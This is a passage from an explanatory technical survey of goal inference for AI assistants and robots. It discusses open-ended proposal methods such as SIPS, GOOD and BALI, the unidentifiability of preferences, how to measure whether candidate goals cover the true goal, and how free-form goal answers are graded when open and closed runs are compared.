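2. weights each new word by how common it is and how well a plan for it explains all the actions so far, divided by the probability of proposing that word;
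3. multiplies the weight of each word kept from earlier steps by the probability of the latest action under that word;
4. draws N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

Suppose the agent puts I on top of N and K, and the algorithm proposes PINK. The agent then puts T on top of P. A system that only completed letters would still propose PINK, because it completes INK. But an agent who wanted to spell PINK would need the P next and would be unlikely to cover it. The planning model gives that action a low probability under PINK, so PINK loses most of its weight and will probably drop out at the fourth step.

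As a made-up example, suppose T is on R, so that moving it makes sense for DRINK. PINK is twice as common as DRINK, both words explain the earlier actions equally well, and the algorithm proposes PINK four times as often. Because of the division in the second step, each copy of PINK gets half the weight of a copy of DRINK. With four times as many copies, PINK has twice the total weight on average, matching how common it is. Without the division, PINK would get extra weight just because the algorithm proposes it more often. Now suppose T is then put on P, a move with a probability of 2% under PINK and 50% under DRINK. The odds go from 2 to 1 in favour of PINK to 12.5 to 1 against it.

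In the earlier example of an agent spelling BAD, this algorithm could have proposed BAD as soon as A was on top of D.

### The Block Words experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with 100 people on 16 scenarios, and each person saw eight of them. Participants watched an agent stack blocks and typed guesses at the word it was spelling whenever the video paused. Earlier versions of the task supplied 5 to 20 possible words. In this version, the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words. Participants earned 10/n cents for a set of n guesses that included the right word, the same rule as the precision measure used in goal recognition.

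Some scenarios were straightforward. Others resembled the PINK example, began with misleading actions, or ended in an uncommon word such as WIZARD. The researchers also tested an exact method that considered every possible word from the start, and a bottom-up method that only completed letters and did no planning.

Open-ended SIPS matched people's guesses slightly better than the alternatives did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for the exact method and 0.30 to 0.32 for bottom-up guessing. One half of the participants scored 0.44 against the other half. The differences between the methods are small, and the researchers had tuned the models to the same participants' answers. Stronger evidence that people both plan and guess comes from the scenarios like PINK, where people and open-ended SIPS were both considerably more accurate than bottom-up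 guessing.

The savings in computation were much larger. The two sampling methods below used ten hypotheses:

| Method | Planner | Average probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Quicker | 15.3% | 7.31 |
| Exact | Slower | 18.6% | 37.95 |
| Open-ended SIPS | Quicker | 17.8% | 0.26 |
| Open-ended SIPS | Slower | 19.1% | 1.18 |
| Bottom-up guessing | None | 13.9% | 0.0008 |

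These percentages are all low partly because there were hundreds of possible words. Open-ended SIPS was about 30 times faster than the exact method and gave the true word at least as much probability.

This measure rewards overconfidence, so an approximation can score higher than the exact answer. Suppose two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%. A method that reports those figures assigns the true word an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A method that always gives the likelier word 100% averages 60%. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for open-ended SIPS with ten hypotheses, so a single run could give a much worse answer than the average suggests.

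Block Words has a large goal space, but its goals are limited to words in a dictionary, which made the exact comparison possible. All three methods would probably fail to infer the goal of an agent spelling a surname that isn't in the dictionary.

### Goals proposed during a conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use a similar cycle for goals stated in ordinary sentences. In their method, GOOD (Goals fOr Open-ended Dialogue), a robot asks questions and a language model interprets the replies. GOOD scores a candidate goal by prompting the language model to play a person with that goal, then reading the probability that the model assigns to the user's actual words. If the candidates are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles" and the user says "I'd like something sweet", cocoa becomes more likely.

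The list starts with only an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model simulates a person with no stated goal. This is a catch-all hypothesis, and the language model supplies its likelihood, which a designer would otherwise have to choose. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", those words may be more probable from a person with no stated goal than from one who wants cocoa or noodles. The language model then proposes new goals, and the method scores the list again. Each round, the method also drops goals that seem irrelevant or have been the least likely for several rounds. The robot acts on the few most likely goals that remain.

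This trigger can fail when a listed goal is close to the true one. Suppose the user wants ice cream and the list contains cake. A person who wants cake is probably more likely to say "something sweet" than a person with no stated goal, so GOOD would keep cake and propose no new goals until a later reply contradicted it.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring step by itself on multiple-choice questions with five answers. They wrote four paraphrases of each answer, which gave 20 candidate goals, and checked whether the top candidate was a paraphrase of the right answer. Guessing would score 20%. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 94.4%. Adding the catch-all Unspecified Goal lowered the score to 93.2%, so it rarely displaced a right answer. The list always contained paraphrases of the right answer, so this closed-set evaluation did not measure how often the method detects that the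 right goal is missing.

They then tested the whole system with ten simulated shoppers and five simulated users of a household robot, all played by a language model. Raters compared the final shopping basket or the robot's actions with the user's profile. GOOD did better than a version in which a language model picked the most likely goal without calculating probabilities. Human raters found no significant difference between GOOD and a version that kept no list of goals and acted directly on the conversation. Language-model raters preferred GOOD to that version for shopping but not for household tasks.

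These tests used one run per profile and only 13 and 19 sets of human ratings, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The ratings also don't measure how often the list included the user's real goal, since a robot can fill a reasonable basket even when that goal is missing. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses GOOD as a baseline in a cooking study.

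### Goals built from a grammar

A designer can also define a large goal space by choosing some basic conditions and rules for combining them. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) did this with temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Their formulas state what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and which things must happen before others. For setting a dinner table, the correct formula required keeping both hands away from the centrepiece, placing every piece needed for the meal, and placing the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

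A single demonstration fits many such formulas. If someone places a fork, a knife and a spoon in that order, they may care about the whole order, part of it or none of it, and seven sets of ordering rules fit what they did. With eight pieces, more than 65,000 sets fit. A likelihood that only checks whether the demonstration satisfies a formula can't distinguish between them. When Shah and colleagues used such a likelihood, the posterior gave higher probability to simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that captured little of the task.

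A better likelihood accounts for what else the person could have done. There are six ways to order three pieces. If the person doesn't care about the order, fork-knife-spoon has a probability of 1/6, and if they require that order, the probability is 1. Three demonstrations in the same order are 6³ = 216 times as likely if the person requires it. Shah and colleagues use a simpler rule with a similar effect. Each extra condition doubles a formula's likelihood, provided the demonstration satisfies the whole formula. In their simulated test, this rule recovered more of the true formula.

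The choice of grammar and prior also limited what the system could learn. One of the three priors allowed only tasks whose steps all had a fixed order. In one simulated task, an agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in order but could visit 2 and 4 at any time. No formula under that prior was correct for this task, so the researchers left the prior out of the test.

Another prior favoured long chains of steps. On a task with a fixed order, it did better than the remaining prior when there were few demonstrations, but it hadn't recovered the full formula after 30. On 71 real demonstrations of table setting, it added a rule that the fork must come before the spoon, which people had followed in all but four cases. The remaining prior had the correct formula among its top five regardless of the number of demonstrations.

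### Goals written as programs

Programs can express goals that involve counting, sorting and exceptions. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a vision-language model receives one to three demonstrations and writes Python programs that might explain them. One program might represent the goal "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner scores each program by how sensibly the demonstration carries it out, and the model uses the scores to write better programs.

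The scores also favour specific explanations. Most ordinary ways of moving a mug to a coaster tilt it at some point, so a demonstration in which the mug stays upright is evidence for a program that requires it to.

On simulated tasks about arranging objects, the method succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after learning from three demonstrations, compared with 22% for a version without the planner's scores. For tasks that also involved counting or conditions, the success rates were 24% and 14%.

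*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses programs as reward functions. A language model writes code that should give an expert's states higher rewards than other states, receives examples that the code scored wrongly, and edits it. The method keeps the best versions and repeats the process, calling the model about 2,000 times per task. With GPT-4o, it produced rewards for four simulated movement tasks. Agents trained on them earned 77% to 97% as much true reward as agents trained directly on the true reward.

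This means a designer doesn't have to choose features, since a program can calculate new ones. But it can only calculate them from what the system records. In the earlier example of a person walking through a park, no program can reward parks if the map doesn't mark them.

Neither study measured how varied people's own goals are. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent games in a virtual child's bedroom and translated 98 of them into a formal language. The games used 126 distinct structures. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of uses, and the top three combine to describe throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the structures appeared only once, and together these accounted for about 12% of uses. By the Good-Turing method, the next structure someone uses therefore has roughly a 12% chance of being new, although structures within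 one game aren't independent draws.

Unlike a fixed list, a grammar can often express a new structure by combining familiar parts. But Davidson and colleagues added to their language as games required it and left out two games that were too complex to model. The 98 games therefore can't show how often another person's game would require a further addition to the language.

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates games. Human raters could not reliably distinguish its games from people's when the two were of similar kinds. When the model generated kinds of games that nobody in the study had invented, raters scored them 1.2 to 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Davidson and colleagues suggest using the model as a prior for goal inference but haven't tested this use. It would probably work best for goals similar to those it already had examples of.

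### When too many goals fit

A larger goal space is more likely to contain the true goal, but it also contains more wrong goals that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the extreme case, in which a person could have any reward function and any planner, meaning any way of acting on that reward function, including biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.

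For the person who walks through the park, at least three explanations fit:

| Reward | Planner | What a helpful robot would do in a new town |
|---|---|---|
| Likes parks | Picks the best route | Go through the park |
| Dislikes parks | Picks the worst route | Avoid the park |
| Has no preference | Follows a fixed habit | Take any route |

The planners can be defined so that all three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, in which case watching more walks in more towns wouldn't distinguish them. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

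Choosing the simplest explanation may not recover a person's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the first two explanations are about equally simple. The third needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person's preferences and biases would be longer than these degenerate explanations. Their reasons are that human biases are complicated, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating preferences from mistakes.

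Those reasons show that the realistic account is complex, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour may be complicated because it comes from complicated preferences and biases, and describing them could then be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would also count against physics, since a record of every event fits the evidence as well as any set of laws, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity doesn't help identify the laws.

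This reply weakens the conjecture but doesn't deal with the reversed explanation. If reversing the planner and reward adds three bits to the program, a standard simplicity prior favours the original by only 2³, or 8 to 1. A designer can rule out complete reversals by assumption, but partial ones remain, such as a person who picks the worst route only near parks. All these explanations give the same predictions of where the person will walk, but which one is right matters when a robot has to choose on the person's behalf.

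Practical systems avoid most of the problem by making assumptions about how people plan. Open-ended SIPS and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* both assume that people usually choose efficient ways to reach their goals, which rules out the walker who always picks the worst route. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observations alone can't establish them. When the assumption is false, the system can wrongly infer a preference from a bad habit, as with the smoker who wants to stop.

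Even with a fixed planner, many goals can fit the observed actions, so a prior is needed to choose between them. Zandonati and colleagues write that without a prior, the search through possible programs becomes degenerate. In Block Words, a prior based on word frequencies in ordinary text matched people's guesses much less well than a flattened version, in which a word 10,000 times as common as another was only about 10 times as likely to be the goal. People apparently expect rarer words in a word game than in everyday writing.

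### Measuring whether the proposals include the true goal

A system that generates its own candidate goals can still compare only those candidates. In one example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model writes 20 hypotheses about a colleague's food preferences before it observes what the colleague does. If all 20 are wrong and no later step adds a better one, the system has a closed list, even though no designer wrote it.

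In one Block Words scenario, the true word was CHUMP, but the agent's early actions also fit JUMP and HUMP. The exact method gave CHUMP a noticeable probability by the tenth action, but most people, and open-ended SIPS with two hypotheses, did not propose it until the twelfth and last action. Until then, CHUMP was in effect an out-of-set goal for them, even though it was an allowed answer throughout.

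If each proposal independently has a probability r of being the true goal, the chance that N proposals include it is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − r)^N

With r = 1%, 20 proposals include the true goal 18% of the time and 240 include it 91% of the time. With r = 0.1%, 240 proposals include it only 21% of the time, and if r is zero, they never include it, however many there are. Proposals from a language model are often less varied than this formula assumes. Ma and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, so asking again about the same conversation would produce much the same goals.

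A designer can measure coverage by recording every goal the system proposes and counting the test cases in which the true goal is among them. The designer should count separately for each fraction of the actions the system has seen, because a goal first proposed at the last step is little use to an assistant. If the system has to choose one of its proposals, coverage limits its accuracy just as the share of listed goals does in the earlier formula for real accuracy.

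With 60% coverage and 80% accuracy on covered cases, overall accuracy is 48%. Perfect scoring would raise it to 60%, so this designer would need better proposals to exceed that.

When the system infers the wrong goal, the designer can add the true goal to the proposals by hand and run the scoring again. If the true goal now scores highest, the proposals caused the error. If it still doesn't, the prior or the model of behaviour needs to be improved. Anschel and Keren did the reverse in their test, deleting the true destination.

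The Good-Turing method can help the designer decide whether to generate more proposals. Suppose 200 independent proposals for one scene don't include the true goal. If only four of them occur exactly once, the chance that the next proposal is new is about 2%, and the designer probably needs a different way of generating goals. If 80 occur exactly once, the chance is about 40%, and more proposals might be enough.

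Zandonati and colleagues report part of this information by counting how often the system ranked the correct program first, or in its top five or ten. Its top five did about as well as people, but each person gave only one explanation, so the system had four extra chances. The system did better with five programs than with one, so it sometimes generated the correct program but ranked it too low.

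On a real robot, the same method found the correct program for three of four tasks, and it failed on the fourth task even with three demonstrations instead of one. A record of its proposals would show whether it ever proposed the right program for that task. The goals in such a test should come from people who didn't build the system, because coverage will look too high if the same language model writes both the test goals and the proposals.

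## Scoring free-form goals and comparing open with closed runs

A program can grade a recogniser that picks from a list by comparing its choice with the correct label. If the recogniser writes the goal in its own words, a grader has to decide whether "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" is close enough to "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh". Different graders can give the same answers very different scores, so a comparison of open and closed runs needs a grader that treats both fairly.

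### Too general, too specific or just worded differently

In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe what each person was trying to do in recordings of people using websites and Android phones. The recordings came from datasets in which people carry out a written instruction, so that instruction served as the reference answer.

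The study's grading rule compares goals by what would achieve them. Goal A *satisfies* goal B if every reasonable way of achieving A also achieves B. For example, "buy the earliest ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a ticket to Edinburgh", but not vice versa. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and partially match if only one does. The rule allows for paraphrase, so "a large dining table" matches "a dining table for 10-12 people" on a website that classifies such tables as large.

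People graded 100 answers from each model for the web recordings:

| Standard | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded actions achieve the stated goal | 86% | 87% |
| At least a partial match with the reference | 86% | 80% |
| Full match | 44% | 58% |

GPT-4 tended to give more general answers and Gemini more detailed ones, so GPT-4 is ahead if partial matches count and Gemini is ahead if they don't. Which standard is better depends on the use. "Book a flight to Paris" is enough for an assistant that suggests hotels, but not for one that buys the ticket. Counting partial matches is too weak a standard to use alone, because a goal as vague as "use the website" would match every recording.

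Even a strict grader can penalise a sensible inference. In one recording, someone chose a truck because it was the only one with 12-inch wheels. It was also the cheapest, so annotators assumed price was the reason, and nothing in the recording contradicted this.

### Agreement between people

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When human graders judged whether one goal satisfies another, kappa was 0.77 on the web recordings and 0.86 on the Android ones. The graders were three of the study's authors, so people who hadn't written the rules might agree less.

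Berkovitch and colleagues also asked two people unfamiliar with the datasets to describe the goals. Their descriptions matched the reference 80% of the time on the web and 76% on Android. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) suggest treating such figures as a practical upper limit for models.

That seems too pessimistic for Android, where the two people matched each other 94% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from the references. For example, if the instruction was to turn WiFi on and it was already on, the recording only showed someone opening the WiFi settings, so both people could reasonably describe the goal as viewing the settings. A model trained on these datasets might score above 76% by learning what kinds of instructions their writers tend to give, without understanding users any better.

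Asking users to state their goals avoids part of this problem. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses phone logs from 90 people who wrote a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. The benchmark also includes many intentions generated by language models, which are weaker evidence of what people want.

### What automatic graders get wrong

Exact matching rejects every paraphrase, so it suits only short, standard answers, such as the word an agent is spelling with blocks. Measures of shared wording can give a paraphrase partial credit, but they also give high scores to wrong goals that are worded similarly. For example, "book a flight to Paris on Monday" and "book a flight to Paris on Tuesday" share nearly all their words.

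Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, compared several graders with human judgements of whether two descriptions meant the same task. They used 400 pairs, with a tenth set aside for choosing thresholds. Their published figures imply that about 40% of the test pairs really matched. A grader's reported accuracy is then 40% × (share of true matches it accepts) / (share of its accepted answers that are true matches):

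| Grader | True matches it accepts | Accepted answers that are true matches | Kappa | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 89.0% | 51.6% | 0.30 | 69% |
| BLEU (shared phrases) | 78.7% | 52.9% | 0.30 | 60% |
| Bi-Fact | 79.9% | 65.8% | 0.51 | 49% |
| Entailment model | 47.0% | 89.5% | 0.47 | 21% |
| Language model judge | 38.2% | 90.9% | 0.40 | 17% |

The same answers would therefore score anywhere from 17% to 69%. The language model judge comes from Berkovitch and colleagues, who measured a kappa of 0.48 between its judgments and people's. They recommended it for development, with human grading for final results. Newer models may be better judges, but a designer would still need to check them against people.

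Bi-Fact also uses a language model, but has it split each description into separate facts. If the reference is "book a business-class flight to Paris" and the answer is "book a flight to Paris", both facts in the answer are correct, so precision is 100%. The answer includes two of the reference's three facts, so recall is 67% and F1 is 80%. Bi-Fact shows what the answer left out, but it treats all facts as equally important. "Book a business-class flight to Rome" gets an F1 of 67%, although it would send the user to the wrong city.

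Repeated grading can also change the score. Cohen and colleagues found that Bi-Fact scores varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.016, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 could be noise.

Some judges grade plausibility instead of correctness. The judge prompt in *FC-MIR* (2025), a system that infers intent from phone screens, includes a rating for whether the generated intent is "reasonable and relevant". Someone looking at flights might want to book one, or might only be checking what a friend paid. A judge using that criterion could give either answer full marks.

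Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested a judge on recordings from smart glasses. The judge scored each inferred goal as 1 (very relevant), 0.5 (borderline) or 0 (irrelevant). In their dataset, 348 people acted out scripted scenes, such as standing at a recycling bin with the goal of finding out whether an item was recyclable.

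The researchers then compared how the judge and human raters ranked pairs of inferred goals. When the judge had the reference goal and the script's cues, it agreed with people 76.8% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (75.2%). When it had only a description of the video, its agreement with people fell to 63.0%. These results support using the judge to rank systems, but they don't show that its scores are right, because a judge that scored every answer too high by the same amount would rank the pairs in the same order.

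The remaining option is to grade the help a system gives. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) measured goal accuracy and helpfulness separately in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Helpfulness matters more to users, and scoring it avoids arguments about how a goal is worded. But a wrong inference can score well if the inferred goal requires the same actions as the true one, and a correct inference can score badly because the robot plans poorly.

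### The same cooking task with and without a list

The most direct evidence on closed lists comes from the cooking study that used GOOD as a baseline. The study introduced BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), a robot system that infers what a person is cooking from their words and actions. BALI looks several steps ahead and chooses actions that fit the likely dishes. The researchers ran BALI and other systems with and without a list of possible recipes.

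The simulated person cooked one of 30 recipes, which covered six types of dish, including pasta, smoothies and parfaits. A language model proposed 50 food preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and the researchers matched them to the recipes by hand. For each of the 967 pairs of preferences that shared at least one recipe, they randomly chose a shared recipe. The recipes took 22.7 steps on average. The person and the robot took turns, and every step beyond those in the recipe counted as a robot mistake.

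BALI could also ask questions, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It estimated a question's value as the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs about the goal:

value = H(before) − average H(after), where H = −Σ p(g)·log₂ p(g), summing over every candidate goal g

Suppose four dishes are equally likely, so that H is 2 bits. If two are warm and two are chilled, asking whether the person wants a warm or a chilled dish leaves two dishes whatever the answer. H falls to 1 bit, so the question is worth 1 bit. BALI asks it only if that value outweighs the penalty for interrupting the person.

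For simplicity, BALI assumes that all answers are equally likely, which can make it overvalue some questions. If three of the four dishes contain fruit, "yes" leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty and "no" leaves none. BALI would average these to 0.79 and score the question at 1.21 bits, more than the question about temperature. But "yes" is three times as likely as "no", so the correct average is 1.19 and the question is worth only 0.81 bits.

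These results are for systems that the researchers tested in both open and closed runs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of time steps at which the robot's best guess was right, and top-3 accuracy is the share at which the right dish was among its best three guesses.

| System | Mistakes, open | Mistakes, closed | Top-1, open | Top-1, closed | Top-3, open | Top-3, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
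| Small language model | 13.09 | 6.20 | 56.4% | 53.5% | 87.3% | 83.9% |
| Larger language model | 11.40 | 6.21 | 45.4% | 51.2% | 74.9% | 83.1% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 4.98 | 56.7% | 49.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 1.92 | 57.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| BALI, with questions | 4.10 | 1.64 | 75.2% | 64.0% | 98.8% | 90.3% |

(Both rows for BALI use the small language model.)

Every system made far fewer mistakes with the list. Mistakes fell by 61% for BALI without questions and by 63% for GOOD. This is good evidence that a list containing the right goal helps a robot act, because the researchers counted extra steps against the same recipes in both runs and didn't need to interpret any free-form answers.

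With the list, however, top-1 accuracy fell for three of the five systems and top-3 accuracy fell for four. It would be surprising if knowing the possible dishes really made GOOD worse at identifying them while cutting its mistakes by more than half.

A difference in grading could explain this. The main text doesn't specify how the researchers matched free-form guesses to the 30 recipes, which averaged five per type of dish. If "parfait" counted as correct in the open run but the closed run required the right parfait, the closed run was harder. A robot that always identified the type but guessed at random among five recipes would score 100% under the first rule and 20% under the second.

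The candidate lists may also have differed in length. GOOD drops unlikely goals as a conversation continues, so its open run may have had only a few goals to rank, while its closed run had 30. The right dish is more likely to be in the top three of a shorter list, provided the system has proposed it.

In the open runs, BALI with questions reportedly made its last incorrect guess 6% to 7% of the way through the interaction. If every later guess was right, top-1 accuracy should be at least 93%, but the reported figures are 75.2% with the small model and 78.9% with a larger one. The timing figure may count a guess as correct whenever the right dish is among the top three, or it may leave out interactions in which the robot never settled on the right dish. Until the researchers clarify this, the 11-point lead over the closed run is weak evidence that questions work better without a list.

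The list may also have helped the robots in ways unrelated to inference. A list of 30 recipes shows what kinds of meals are likely, so a language model can choose more suitable actions even if it hasn't identified the recipe the person is making. "Closed" can also mean anything from a list of names to detailed knowledge of every goal. In another closed version, BALI also had many examples of how to prepare each recipe. It made only 0.12 mistakes on average without asking questions. When it could ask them, it made none, and its top-1 accuracy was 95.0%.

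The closed run also never included a person cooking something that wasn't on the list. Its 1.92 mistakes are the equivalent of in-set accuracy, and a real kitchen would add cases with missing recipes. Let M be the average number of mistakes BALI would make with a list that lacked the right recipe. If the open version makes 4.90 mistakes whatever the person is cooking, the two versions do equally well when:

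q = (4.90 − 1.92) / (M − 1.92)

If M were 13, about as many as the weakest systems made in the open run, the list would be worth using if fewer than 27% of people cooked something else. If M were 8, the limit would be 49%. Nobody has measured M, and the assumption about the open version may be too generous, because a language model can probably propose oatmeal or a fruit smoothie more easily than a family's own invention.

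The researchers also tried BALI on a real robot with three members of their research group who hadn't worked on the project. Each person named the recipe at the end and pointed out actions that didn't fit it. When one asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, the robot began blending before it had fetched all the ingredients. Asking people to name their recipe afterwards would suit a larger study, since they could cook whatever they liked, but the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

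### Multiple choice and free response

Veerabadran and colleagues tested the same recordings in two formats. In one, the model chose from four possible goals, and in the other, it wrote an answer itself and the judge scored the goal's relevance.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 87.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 71.5% | 24.7% |
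| Llama 3.2 11B | 43.1% | 32.0% |

Guessing explains little of the gap for GPT-4.1. If it knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 88%, so guessing accounts for about 4 of the 33 points. The options also show what kind of goal to look for and how much detail to include. Someone holding an empty flour packet might want to add flour to a shopping list, find a substitute or look up a recipe. If only the first of these is among the options, the model can rule out the other two.

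The two scores aren't on the same scale, however, because free responses could earn half a point. The human baseline covers only multiple choice, where people scored 93% on the harder questions. Some of the gap could therefore come from recordings that fit several goals, on which nobody could score 100% without answer options.

The format also changed the ranking of the weaker models. The small Qwen model beat Llama by 28 points on multiple choice but lost by 7 on free response. The top four of the eight models kept the same order, so multiple choice was a fair guide to which models were best, but not to how useful they would be.

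One way to score a free-form answer is to replace it with the closest option and grade it as multiple choice. When Veerabadran and colleagues tried this, agreement with human raters was 67.8%, compared with 76.8% for the best judge. Even a relevant answer that isn't among the options has to be matched to one of them, which brings back the problem that free response was meant to avoid.

Giving models answer options can make them less accurate. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, removed the options from HiToM, a test of what one character in a story believes about another's beliefs. Models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, became markedly more accurate. Gong and colleagues found that with options available, these models tended to look for the most likely match instead of working through the story.

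A limit on response length may have contributed. The standard setting allowed 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Some responses may have been cut off before the model reached an answer. If comparing options makes a response longer, removing the options could raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in reasoning mode rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

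Free response doesn't guarantee that a model has worked out the answer properly either. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined HiToM questions of the form "where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" For 85% of questions with four levels of belief, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a simpler question about fewer people, so a model could ignore most of the characters and still be right. The paper introduced questions that need separate evidence for each level, and used free response so that models couldn't rely on answer options. On these questions, average accuracy for four leading models fell from 73.5% with one level to 20.0% with four.

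### A fair paired comparison

A grader can create a gap in measured accuracy between open and closed runs even when the goals are identical and the inferences are equally good. Suppose a system infers the right goal in half of the cases in both runs. In the closed run, it copies the reference wording from the list of goals, and the grader accepts all of its correct answers. In the open run, it paraphrases, and the grader accepts only 60% of its correct answers. Measured accuracy is then 50% in the closed run and 30% in the open run, although the list did not improve the system's inferences.

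A better comparison would work as follows:

1. Collect goals from people who didn't build the system, and keep the cases whose goals turn out not to be on the list.
2. Run the same system on every case with and without the list. Keep the model, the time limit and the number of questions allowed the same, and give the system no extra information about the listed goals.
3. Decide in advance how specific an answer must be, using the same rule as for labelling a log: two goals are different only if they call for different help.
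4. Give both sets of answers to the same graders without telling them which run each came from. If a language model does the grading, have people check a sample from each run and report its errors for the two runs separately.
5. Record what the system does as well as what it infers, including wrong actions, delays and questions. A run with fewer mistakes isn't clearly better if it asks three times as many questions.
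6. Report listed and unlisted goals separately, so that readers can combine them using their own estimate of q.

The closed run should also let the system answer "none of these". To measure how much extra information about each goal helps, a designer can add a third run that includes it.

Using the same cases for both runs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that in 200 cases, both runs are right in 100, only the closed run is right in 30 and only the open run is right in 20. The closed run's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. With the same accuracies on two separate samples of 200, the margin would be about 9.5 points.

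This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. The cooking study's 967 cases covered only 30 recipes, about 32 cases each, and a robot that misunderstands a recipe in one case will probably misunderstand it in others. A designer should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole recipes, or whole people if each person supplies several goals. Adding recipes would reduce the margin more than adding pairs of preferences for the same 30.
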